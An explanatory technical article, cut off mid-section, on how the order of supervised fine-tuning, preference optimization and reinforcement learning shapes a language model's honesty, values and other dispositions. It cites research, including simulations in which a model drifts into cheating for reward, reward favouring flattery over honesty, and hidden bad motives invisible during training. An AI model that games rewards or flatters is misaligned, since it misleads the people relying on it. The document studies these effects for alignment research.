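# How the order of persona, principle and preference fine-tuning stages shapes a language model's final dispositions

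## The stages of post-training and what each one teaches

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train it in stages. The first stage, pretraining, adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions of the next token across trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and computer code. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it does not reliably answer questions, refuse dangerous requests or keep to one manner of speaking. Post-training is the further training that turns the base model into an assistant.

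Post-training also runs in stages. A stage is one continuous run of training with its own data and objective, starting from the weights the previous run left. A saved copy of the weights at any point is a checkpoint. Every stage changes the same weights, so each round of updating risks eroding what earlier rounds established, as *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Such losses are called catastrophic interference. The order of the stages may therefore affect how the finished model behaves.

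### From raw text to example answers

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is a useful example because the institute published the data and checkpoints for every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes models of two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The version that reasons at length before answering then trained on about 2.3 million example answers, 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and about 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Training the larger model took about 56 days, of which post-training took only nine.

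Midtraining comes between pretraining and the example answers. The model still trains on documents, but on a smaller and more specialized selection. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens, heavy in mathematics and code, with some instructions and worked reasoning to prepare for post-training. In *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) tested the effect of midtraining by pretraining small models and varying the mix. In their largest model, with a billion weights, a mix containing 20% code cut the prediction error on Python after later fine-tuning from 2.17 to 1.89. General instruction data barely changed any of the results. Midtraining seems to help most when its documents resemble the next stage's training data. Some developers now use it to train models on documents about how they should behave.

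Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is usually the first stage that uses conversations. The developer collects prompts with good answers, written by people or by another model, and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the answer, $y_t$ for its $t$-th token, and $\pi_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model with weights $\theta$ assigns. The loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

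$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right].$$

The SFT loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each token of the example answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The loss doesn't include any information about why the answer is good or which other answers would be bad. It also has no term that keeps the model close to the earlier checkpoint, so how far SFT moves the model depends on the data and on the size and number of the training steps.

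### Preference optimization, beta and the reference model

Preference optimization trains the model to favor answers that a judge rated better over answers that the judge rated worse. In the older form, which OpenAI used for InstructGPT in 2022, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a separate reward model to their choices. The reward model assigns a score $r(x,y)$ to any answer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to maximize

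$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of an earlier checkpoint, normally the one SFT produced. The KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and the coefficient $\beta$ (beta) sets how heavily the objective penalizes that movement. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was fitted to, and without a penalty the model may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

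The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

So the new model is the old one, reweighted by reward. Suppose that after SFT a model gives 99 honest answers for every flattering one, and that the flattering answer earns one more point of reward. With $\beta = 1$, the odds of an honest answer fall from 99 to 1 to about 36 to 1, and the model is still mostly honest. With the same starting point and reward but $\beta = 0.1$, the reward difference multiplies the odds of flattery by about 22,000, making the flattering answer more than 200 times as likely as the honest one. The two answers are equally likely when $\beta$ is roughly 0.22.

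Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same solution without a reward model. They solved the formula above for $r$ and substituted the result into a standard model of how people choose between two options. Let $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, which is positive when the model gives the answer $y$ a higher probability than the reference model does. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the loss is

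$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the model equals its reference, so $h$ is zero for both answers and the loss is $\log 2$. Training lowers it by making the preferred answer more likely than it was in the reference model, relative to the rejected one. Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly get more weight.

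Beta only partly protects the reference model's behavior. The DPO loss on a single pair keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, so beta discourages movement but does not prevent it, and the length of training still matters. Ettinger and colleagues found that stopping early was important for good results. The penalty also covers only the prompts in the preference data, so behavior on quite different prompts may change without being penalized. Finally, the reference is a single checkpoint, so if a persona stage and a principle stage came before it, the penalty protects only the mixture of the two that remained by then.

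### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

The last stage in the common recipe is reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as math problems with known solutions or code with tests. This training is on-policy, meaning the model trains on answers it has just produced. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which the older preference pipeline also used, makes high-reward answers more likely and limits the size of each update. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does this with less compute by sampling several answers to one prompt and comparing each reward with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the correct answers count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25.

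Many developers drop the KL penalty at this stage. Ettinger and colleagues dropped it for Olmo 3 to allow freer updates and reported no instability as a result. They still limited each update, but the objective did not penalize the model for moving away from its starting checkpoint.

Verma (2026) writes in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste as scored by a learned judge, and reinforcement learning teaches judgment as scored by a program. This is a useful rule of thumb, but Olmo 3 is an exception because its preference stage was mainly meant to improve reasoning.

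### Two meanings of "order"

"Order" can refer to the sequence of algorithms, such as SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, or to the sequence of content they teach. That content may be a persona (a stable set of traits and a manner, taught through what developers call character training), principles (a written constitution or specification, and documents that explain it), or preferences (whatever a group of judges liked better). The two meanings are easy to confuse because developers usually teach preferences with a preference algorithm, but they can teach any of this content with any of the algorithms.

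SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning all teach honesty, in the sense of not asserting what the model has no grounds for, but they may not teach it equally well. For example, a user might ask when a small museum opened, which the model does not know. With SFT, the developer supplies an example answer that admits this and suggests where to look. With DPO, the developer pairs that answer with a confident invented date and marks the admission as better. With reinforcement learning, the developer asks thousands of questions with known answers, and a program gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong one. A model that only copies admissions could learn to say "I don't know" even when it does know. The scoring program discourages this because "I don't know" earns less than a correct answer.

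On a larger scale, Anthropic also uses several methods to teach its Claude models the same values. According to *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026), Claude uses the constitution to generate explanatory material, example conversations, answers in line with its values and rankings of possible answers. Researchers at Anthropic also report that synthetic documents, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each helped to lower Claude's rate of misaligned behavior in tests that tempted it to misbehave and were unlike its training data. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that character training, too, uses the ordinary methods of post-training, with more precise goals for the model's language.

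The training algorithm makes a difference even when the content stays the same. Ettinger and colleagues took answers from a stronger model, Qwen3 32B, and trained an Olmo 3 development checkpoint on them in two ways. Further SFT on the answers lowered the checkpoint's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO, with the same answers as the preferred half of each pair and answers from a far weaker model as the rejected half, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9. The rejected answers gave DPO extra information, so the comparison does not fully isolate the algorithm. Still, it means that an experiment that swaps SFT and DPO cannot by itself show what happens when a developer swaps persona and preference data. Most published experiments on order vary the algorithms, or the order of safety and helpfulness data, and few vary persona, principle and preference content directly.

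### Why developers use the standard order

SFT comes first for mostly practical reasons. A base model may respond to a question with more questions, and SFT gets it to produce answers worth comparing. In the original recipe those answers become the preference pairs, which is why Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT checkpoint as the reference model whenever they have it. Reinforcement learning requires more of the starting model, which must already succeed some of the time. If every answer in a GRPO group fails, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

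For placing DPO before reinforcement learning there is some direct evidence. On the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues measured these averages over ten benchmarks:

| Stages | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 72.7 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 71.9 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 74.1 |

The full sequence of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning ends with the highest score. Reinforcement learning added slightly less after DPO (1.4 points) than straight after SFT (1.8), so the gains from the two stages seem mostly additive, rather than one stage making the other more effective. The comparison supports including DPO, but it is much weaker evidence about where DPO should go, partly because no run put DPO last.

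The standard order is also not necessary. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning directly on a base model, without SFT. These arguments for the standard order all concern capability and ease of training, and give no reason to think it is the best order for a model's honesty or character.

Developers also repeat stages. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) lists several patterns. Meta ran six rounds for Llama 3, each with SFT followed by DPO. DeepSeek trained R1 with a little SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning, then SFT again on filtered answers, and then a final round of reinforcement learning. GLM-5 went from reasoning to agentic tasks to general reinforcement learning. For several 2026 models, starting with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, developers trained separate specialist models and then trained one student to match the relevant specialist,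 token by token, on the student's own answers. The developers of the leading closed models do not publish their full recipes, and the "preference stage" of those models may be a dozen stages spread throughout the process.

### Dispositions and how to measure them

A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, such as honesty or deference to the user. A single honest answer does not establish that a model is honest, so researchers give a checkpoint a few hundred varied prompts, have people or another model judge each answer, and count how often the behavior occurs. One rate can be misleading on its own. A model that refuses everything has a harmful-compliance rate (the share of harmful requests it carries out) of zero, but an over-refusal rate (the share of harmless requests it refuses) of 100%.

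Small differences between checkpoints are often noise. If a behavior occurs in 10% of answers to 500 prompts, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. Character is even harder to track because companies change it in small steps, which Lambert observes ordinary benchmarks often don't detect.

With a rate from each checkpoint it is possible to calculate persistence, the share of an earlier stage's effect that remains after a later one. Olmo 3 has no published honesty rate for each stage, but the scores of the 32-billion-weight model show how the calculation works:

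| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 steps of reinforcement learning | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| Chat quality, rated by a model (AlpacaEval 2) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO raised the chat score by 9.5 points. After 750 steps of reinforcement learning, 5.1 of those points (54%) remained, and after 2,300 steps the score was back to exactly its level after SFT. Repeated runs of this benchmark typically differ by a little over one point, so noise is unlikely to explain the decline. The safety score rose by 18 points over the same period, even though the training prompts covered only mathematics, code, exact instructions and general chat.

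## How later training interferes with earlier training

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic interference in 1989, long before post-training, in a chapter titled "Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks" (an older name for neural networks). They also called it the sequential learning problem, since it arises when a network learns things one after another instead of together. Post-training stages also run one after another. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark, TRACE, on which training aligned models on one new task after another weakened their safety, instruction following and general ability.

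### What one training step does to earlier learning

Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the loss on the earlier stage's data, and let $g_{\text{old}}$ be its gradient, the direction in which that loss rises fastest. Define $L_{\text{new}}$ and $g_{\text{new}}$ in the same way for the later stage. A training step in the later stage moves the weights by $-\eta\, g_{\text{new}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The old loss then changes by approximately

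$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\, g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}} + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\, g_{\text{new}}^{\top} H_{\text{old}}\, g_{\text{new}},$$

where the matrix $H_{\text{old}}$ measures how sharply the old loss curves.

The effect of a small training step on the old loss usually depends mostly on whether the gradients of the old and new losses agree. Suppose a network has two weights, a learning rate of 0.1 and $g_{\text{old}} = (2, 0)$. If $g_{\text{new}} = (-1, 3)$, the dot product of the gradients is −2 and the old loss rises by about 0.2. If $g_{\text{new}} = (1, 3)$, the old loss falls by about 0.2, so the new training also improves the old behavior. If $g_{\text{new}} = (0, 3)$, the old loss doesn't change, because the step changes only a weight that the old loss doesn't currently depend on.

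Curvature becomes important when the earlier stage has trained to completion. The gradient of the old loss is then close to zero, so the first term nearly vanishes, and the second term cannot be negative at a minimum. Any step in a direction that the old behavior is sensitive to therefore raises the old loss, even if the new data does not contradict the old data. A single step does little damage, but as the weights move away from the minimum, $g_{\text{old}}$ grows and the first term becomes significant again.

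In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured this kind of conflict in a small image classifier. They trained it on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then on digits alone, and compared each update with the gradient of the clothing loss. The more an update changed the classifier's predictions on digits, the more it tended to point in the direction that raises the clothing loss.

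Interference also depends on how similar the two tasks are. Earlier studies found it worst when the tasks were moderately similar, which researchers have explained by saying that the network reuses features from the old task. *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation* (Jarvis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) disputes that explanation's assumption that individual neurons specialize. If the pattern itself holds for language models, persona and principle training could be especially prone to interference, because they overlap without being the same.

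### Two stages that pull in opposite directions

Suppose a model has a single weight, which starts at 0. Stage A pulls it toward +1 and stage B pulls it toward −1, and each stage leaves 20% of the distance to its target. Stage A moves the weight to 0.8. Stage B then starts 1.8 away from its target and leaves 0.36 of that, so the weight ends at −0.64. In the opposite order it ends at +0.64. Now make B short, so that it leaves 90% of the distance:

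| | A, then B | B, then A |
|---|---|---|
| Both stages long (20% left) | −0.64 | +0.64 |
| B short (90% left) | +0.62 | +0.78 |

With a short B, the weight ends up near A's target whichever stage comes first. In general, if the targets are $a$ and $b$ and the stages leave fractions $r_A$ and $r_B$ of the distance, the gap between the two orders is

$$(1 - r_A)(1 - r_B)\,|a - b|.$$

Two stages commute if their order makes no difference. In this one-weight model, that happens only if both stages have the same target or one stage does nothing. In a model with more weights, stages also commute if they change entirely separate weights. Order therefore matters most when the targets conflict and the later stage is long enough to undo a substantial earlier stage.

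Comparing A-then-B with a run that skips A shows how much of A survives. With a long B, the weight ends at −0.64 after A-then-B and at −0.8 after B alone, a difference of 0.16. Stage A originally moved the weight by 0.8, so its persistence is 20%. With a short B, its persistence is 90%. Without the comparison run, a final value of −0.64 would look as if A had left no trace.

A disposition may also weaken when the later data has nothing to do with it. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived how the share of aligned answers, such as safe ones, changes during SFT. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer will turn out aligned. At each token, the change is proportional to

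$$p\,(1 - p)\,\left(F_{\text{drive}} + F_{\text{rebound}}\right).$$

The driving force $F_{\text{drive}}$ is positive if the new data resembles the model's aligned answers, negative if it resembles the others, and near zero if it resembles neither. In the simplest case, where whatever the model learns on one prompt carries over fully to every other, the rebound force is

$$F_{\text{rebound}} = -p\,C_+ + (1 - p)\,C_-.$$

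$C_+$ and $C_-$ measure how narrow the aligned and non-aligned answers are. They equal 1 if the answers always continue with the same token and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely. If a model gives safe answers 90% of the time and its unsafe answers have ten equally likely openings, the rebound force is −0.89 when all its safe answers open with one stock phrase, but only −0.08 when they also have ten equally likely openings. So a disposition learned from repetitive examples should be easier to reverse, and Huang and colleagues' safety experiments with more and less varied data were consistent with this. The derivation assumes small updates and a stable pattern of influence between prompts, so it may not describe a long later stage well.

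### The gap between sequential and joint training

If a developer cares about both stages, neither order may be good enough. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, compared training in sequence with the best joint solution for SFT and DPO. They measured the gap

$$G_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) - \min_{\theta'}\left[\lambda f_{\text{DPO}}(\theta') + (1-\lambda) f_{\text{SFT}}(\theta')\right],$$

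where $f_{\text{DPO}}$ and $f_{\text{SFT}}$ are the two losses and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight DPO gets. They proved that there are datasets on which DPO followed by SFT never closes this gap, however long both stages run.

The one-weight example makes this less surprising. If each loss is the squared distance to its target and both losses count equally, the best compromise is 0. Making both stages longer moves the result of A-then-B from −0.64 toward −1, further from 0.

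The theorem covers only DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order, and treats the model as a simple function of fixed features. It also proves only that sequential training does poorly on some datasets, so it might do well on others. But Fernando and colleagues also built a toy problem in which some weights suit both losses, and sequential training still did not reach them, because each stage minimizes only its own loss.

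ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT are two ways of training on the SFT and DPO objectives at once. At every step, ALRIGHT makes a DPO update with probability $\lambda$ and an SFT update otherwise. On average these updates follow the combined loss, and the gap between that loss and its best value provably shrinks toward zero as training continues. MAXRIGHT estimates how far each loss is from its own best value, multiplies the DPO and SFT distances by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$ respectively, and updates the objective with the larger weighted distance. This requires separate runs beforehand to find the best values. Evaluating both losses only every $k$ steps saves computation, but with $k = 1{,}000$ training swung back and forth between the objectives.

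Fernando and colleagues tested these methods on Llama 3 8B, using SFT on instructions answered by GPT-4 and DPO on human preferences. With equal weight on both, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the sequentially trained model's answers to the dataset's own in 65.6% of comparisons, compared with 85.8% for ALRIGHT and 86.1% for MAXRIGHT. Computing both losses at every step did about as well (84.2%) but took up to 58% longer than sequential training. The models' general knowledge scores were within a point of each other. As the share of DPO rose, the sequential win rate went from 57% to 66% and back to 59%, so differences of a few points may be noise, but the 20-point gap between sequential training and the other methods probably isn't. On the smaller Pythia 1B, models trained with DPO and then SFT leaned toward the SFT objective even with five times as much DPO.

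Joint training needs both datasets at the start, so it can't be used when the SFT checkpoint must first generate the answers that the next stage trains on.

### When the earlier stage supplies the later stage's answers

Order also matters because on-policy training uses answers the model has just written, so the earlier stage affects which answers the later stage can reward.

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, tested this on mathematics and science questions. SFT is supervised fine-tuning, and RLVR is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. OPD is on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model scores every token. The student was a base model with 4 billion weights, and the teacher had 14 billion. A short round of SFT on the teacher's answers raised the student's best accuracy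 during distillation from 33.6% to 35.4%. Reinforcement learning raised the student's accuracy to 38.5% before distillation, but distillation then lowered it to 28.4% as the student's answers became more like the teacher's. Learning to match the teacher apparently made the student lose some habits that reinforcement learning had rewarded.

With distillation first and reinforcement learning second, accuracy ended between 38.5% and 43.1%. The order of these two stages clearly matters, although the comparison is not an exact swap because the first and second stages used different question sets. Distillation also prepared students for reinforcement learning better than SFT did. Both groups started at similar accuracy, but after 260 steps every student that began with SFT was between 33.4% and 36.8%. The initial variety of their answers does not explain the difference, since the two groups overlapped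 in variety.

Pretraining can have a similar influence. *RL Excursions during Pre-training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues) found that, on harder problems, the choice of pretraining data affected the success of reinforcement learning more than model size did. Preference training on fixed pairs also depends on the checkpoint it starts from. *Select Before Use* (Li, Wu and colleagues) found that the choice of SFT checkpoint substantially changes the final model, and that the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss is often not the best choice.

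Those results mostly concern ability. Geodesic Research, which works on alignment that survives reinforcement learning, applied the same idea to dispositions in July 2026. In Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a simulated model chooses among a few behaviors. Behavior $i$ has probability $\pi_i$ and reward $r_i$, and its score changes in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

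where $\bar r$ is the average reward. Suppose a model solves a coding task politely in 20% of attempts and curtly in 10%, and fails in the rest. A solution earns 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.3. Both kinds of solution beat the average by 0.7, but the polite one gets an update of 0.14 and the curt one only 0.07. Politeness pulls ahead although the reward is indifferent to it. Geodesic proved that, for small enough steps on the exact average reward, the ratio between two equally rewarded best behaviors keeps growing in favor of whichever started out more common.

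A favorable start protects less when the bad behavior earns more reward. In another simulation, honest attempts succeed on 80% of tasks, while a cheat always earns full reward. If cheating is rare at first, the simulated model learns honest work first. But once it works honestly 99% of the time and cheats 1% of the time, the average reward is 0.802. Honest work now scores just below average and cheating far above it, so with enough further training the model ends up cheating. When training uses small random samples of answers, as real training does, a few early cheats can also lead the model to settle on cheating, even from a start that would otherwise have been safe for that length of training.

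Geodesic also simulated good and bad motives that produce identical behavior during training. Which motive was more common at the start affected behavior on unfamiliar tasks but did not change the training curves. Geodesic warns that its results do not prove that real language models behave the same way.

Evidence from large models is mixed. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* applied only SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. These models scored much like the released versions on tests of harmful answers, over-refusal, ethical dilemmas and cheating. Either dispositions from pretraining and SFT survived the later stages, or those stages put little pressure on them. The paper limits its claim to Gemini.

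OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a weaker effect from an earlier stage. Researchers trained a model about the size of o4-mini on documents about aligned or misaligned AI, then post-trained it using a process that closely imitated production. The documents affected behavior in situations close to their content. They made no detectable difference on agentic tests, and the amount of reinforcement learning mattered more than the documents in every test far from their content. This finding and Google DeepMind's can both be right, since OpenAI studied midtraining and Google DeepMind studied SFT.

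### Why on-policy training forgets less

On-policy training also tends to do less damage to earlier learning. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO, an on-policy reinforcement learning method. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old abilities. The tests of old abilities included TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. With GRPO, average performance on the old tests hardly changed as the new skill improved. With SFT it fell, most sharply when the new skill was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the old tests.

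Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same pattern in models from two families. They trained each model on one task and measured the average loss of accuracy on others, including two safety tests. All figures are in percentage points, and a negative loss means that the other scores improved:

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss elsewhere | GRPO gain | GRPO loss elsewhere |
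|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, exact instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, exact instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

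Shenfeld and colleagues favor the explanation that on-policy training finds a solution close to the model's existing behavior. Suppose a question has two acceptable answers, and the model gives the first 60% of the time, the second 10%, and a wrong answer the other 30%. The smallest change that removes all the errors, as measured by KL divergence, keeps the two good answers at 6 to 1, or about 86% and 14%. The divergence from the starting model is then 0.36. If the SFT examples all use the second answer, SFT moves the model toward giving it every time, which would be a divergence of 2.3. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that idealized reinforcement learning reaches the closest solution. Their proof assumes that each update fits the reweighted answers almost exactly, whereas the ordinary gradient steps in Geodesic's simulation would widen the 6-to-1 ratio. So on-policy training may preserve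 a model's dominant habits better than its rarer ones.

In the image classifier, KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while the size of the weight changes explained at most 58%. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated the correct labels that would change the classifier's outputs least, and SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The algorithm therefore seems to matter less than the answers it trains on.

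SimPO, a preference method that used fixed pairs of correct and incorrect answers, caused about as much forgetting as SFT, while a simple on-policy method that learned only from correct answers did about as well as GRPO. DPO on fixed pairs might also lack the on-policy advantage, though unlike SimPO it uses a reference model to limit how far training moves the model.

Chen and colleagues likewise credit on-policy data with reducing forgetting. Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except for Llama models trained on exact instructions. SFT on a single set of answers from the starting model still caused severe forgetting. But when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the data, SFT caused little or no forgetting. A developer could use this method for a persona or principle stage without switching to reinforcement learning.

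They are less convinced that KL divergence fully explains forgetting. Across their runs on two smaller models, its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52. When they trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama on general knowledge, SFT on another model's answers produced a higher KL divergence than SFT on the model's own answers (48 against 39) but a smaller loss on other tasks (28.9 points against 34.6).

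It is also unclear whether larger models forget less. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off under SFT in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights, while Hou and colleagues cite a study in which forgetting worsened as model size increased from 1 to 7 billion weights.

These experiments show that on-policy training has fewer side effects. Most of them did not test whether a disposition survives a reward that opposes it, because the new task did not reward the opposite of an old behavior. Even without such a reward, on-policy training does not always protect earlier behavior, as the decline in Olmo 3's chat quality showed. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the equivalent of reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new target was far from the starting point.

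## Whether preference optimization changes values set by supervised fine-tuning

On-policy methods limit side effects, but a preference stage may directly reward answers that contradict what SFT taught. Researchers have tested this mostly with opinions on public issues, because stances on abortion or immigration are easy to count. Opinions are narrower than dispositions such as honesty, so these experiments are only indirect evidence about persona and principles. Still, they deliberately vary the content of a stage as well as its algorithm.

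### Standard preference data

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' stances through SFT and preference optimization using 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92%.

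Let $v_t(s)$ be the average probability of stance $s$ on a topic at checkpoint $t$. The drift magnitude between the start $t$ and the end $t'$ of a stage is

$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s).$$

The drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps that pass before the stance comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed the models' stances early in training. The researchers trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, on either WildChat, which contains real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, which contains synthetic tasks and answers. On immigration, WildChat raised the neutral share of Llama 3 3B's answers by 38 percentage points, with a drift time of 0.09, meaning that most of the change came in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised the neutral share by only 1 point and the supportive share by 15 points.

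The two datasets lean the same way as the models trained on them. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. In a sample of the neutral WildChat examples, 62% were closer to refusals than to balanced discussion. So the "neutral values" of the model trained on WildChat may largely be refusals learned from an older chatbot. People mostly use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, not to hold opinions.

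The researchers then applied PPO, DPO or SimPO with two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. They conclude that preference optimization caused little or no drift, which slightly overstates their UltraFeedback results. DPO raised support by 7 points or less on abortion, immigration and climate action, but PPO raised support for climate action by 20 points and SimPO raised it by 27. Standard preference data still usually moved stances less than SFT did.

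Bhatia and colleagues attribute the small drifts to a low value gap, meaning that the preferred and rejected answers in most pairs express nearly the same stance. Suppose both answers to a question about immigration avoid taking sides, but the preferred one is clearer and more polite. DPO can lower its loss by making the model clearer and more polite, but the pair gives it almost no information about which stance to take.

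However, the size of the value gap depends on which value is measured. UltraFeedback's ratings cover honesty and truthfulness as well as helpfulness, so the two responses in a pair may differ much more in honesty than in political stance. Training on such a dataset could change how honest a model is without changing its opinions.

### Preference data with a wide value gap

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset in which the two answers always disagreed. They took 9,453 prompts from the standard datasets and had another model, Qwen2.5 72B, write one answer supporting a value and one opposing it. In one version the supporting answer was always the preferred one, and in the other version the opposing answer was. Averaging their results over the 11 topics gives the following changes in the share of the preferred stance, in percentage points:

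| Model and SFT data | Preferred stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Support | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| Llama 3 3B, WildChat | Oppose | 5 | 49 | 1 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Support | −2 | 44 | 15 |
| Qwen3 4B, WildChat | Oppose | 1 | 23 | 0 |
| Llama 3 3B, Alpaca | Support | 5 | 11 | 2 |
| Llama 3 3B, Alpaca | Oppose | 36 | 27 | 2 |

Preference optimization can override values set by supervised fine-tuning. The largest change was on abortion, where DPO made the Llama model fine-tuned on WildChat 90 points more likely to give answers opposing it.

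The differences between algorithms are harder to interpret. The researchers say PPO preserves SFT values because of its KL penalty, and weakening the penalty did allow more drift. But with the same penalty, PPO moved the Alpaca-trained model by as much as 54 points on one topic. They also say DPO mostly amplifies stances the model already leans toward and only partly instills others. Qwen fits this pattern, but the WildChat-trained Llama moved slightly further toward opposition than toward support.

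Another problem is that DPO's learning rate was 20 times as high as PPO's and SimPO's, so some of DPO's advantage may come from larger steps. The Alpaca results need extra caution because the paper prints identical drift magnitudes for Llama and Qwen, which is almost certainly a copying error.

### Eleven opinion mixtures and five training paths

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mixture of opinions, the training algorithms and the order of those algorithms. They used American survey questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The three pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans; college graduates and people with at most a high school education; and evangelical Protestants and everyone else.

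For each pair of groups, they made 11 training sets, in which the share $p$ of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. They trained on half of the questions, each in 25 reworded versions, and tested on the other half to see whether the preference spread to new questions.

The base models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 2 7B each went through five training paths: SFT alone, SFT then DPO, SFT then GRPO, SFT then DPO then GRPO, and SFT then GRPO then DPO. In the main experiment, every stage before the last used a balanced mixture, so only the last stage favored one group.

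If a model gives the first group's majority answer on $n_1$ questions and the second group's on $n_2$, its agreement score is

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}.$$

A score of 0.5 means that the model sides with the two groups equally often. The amplification score measures how much further the model leans than its data did:

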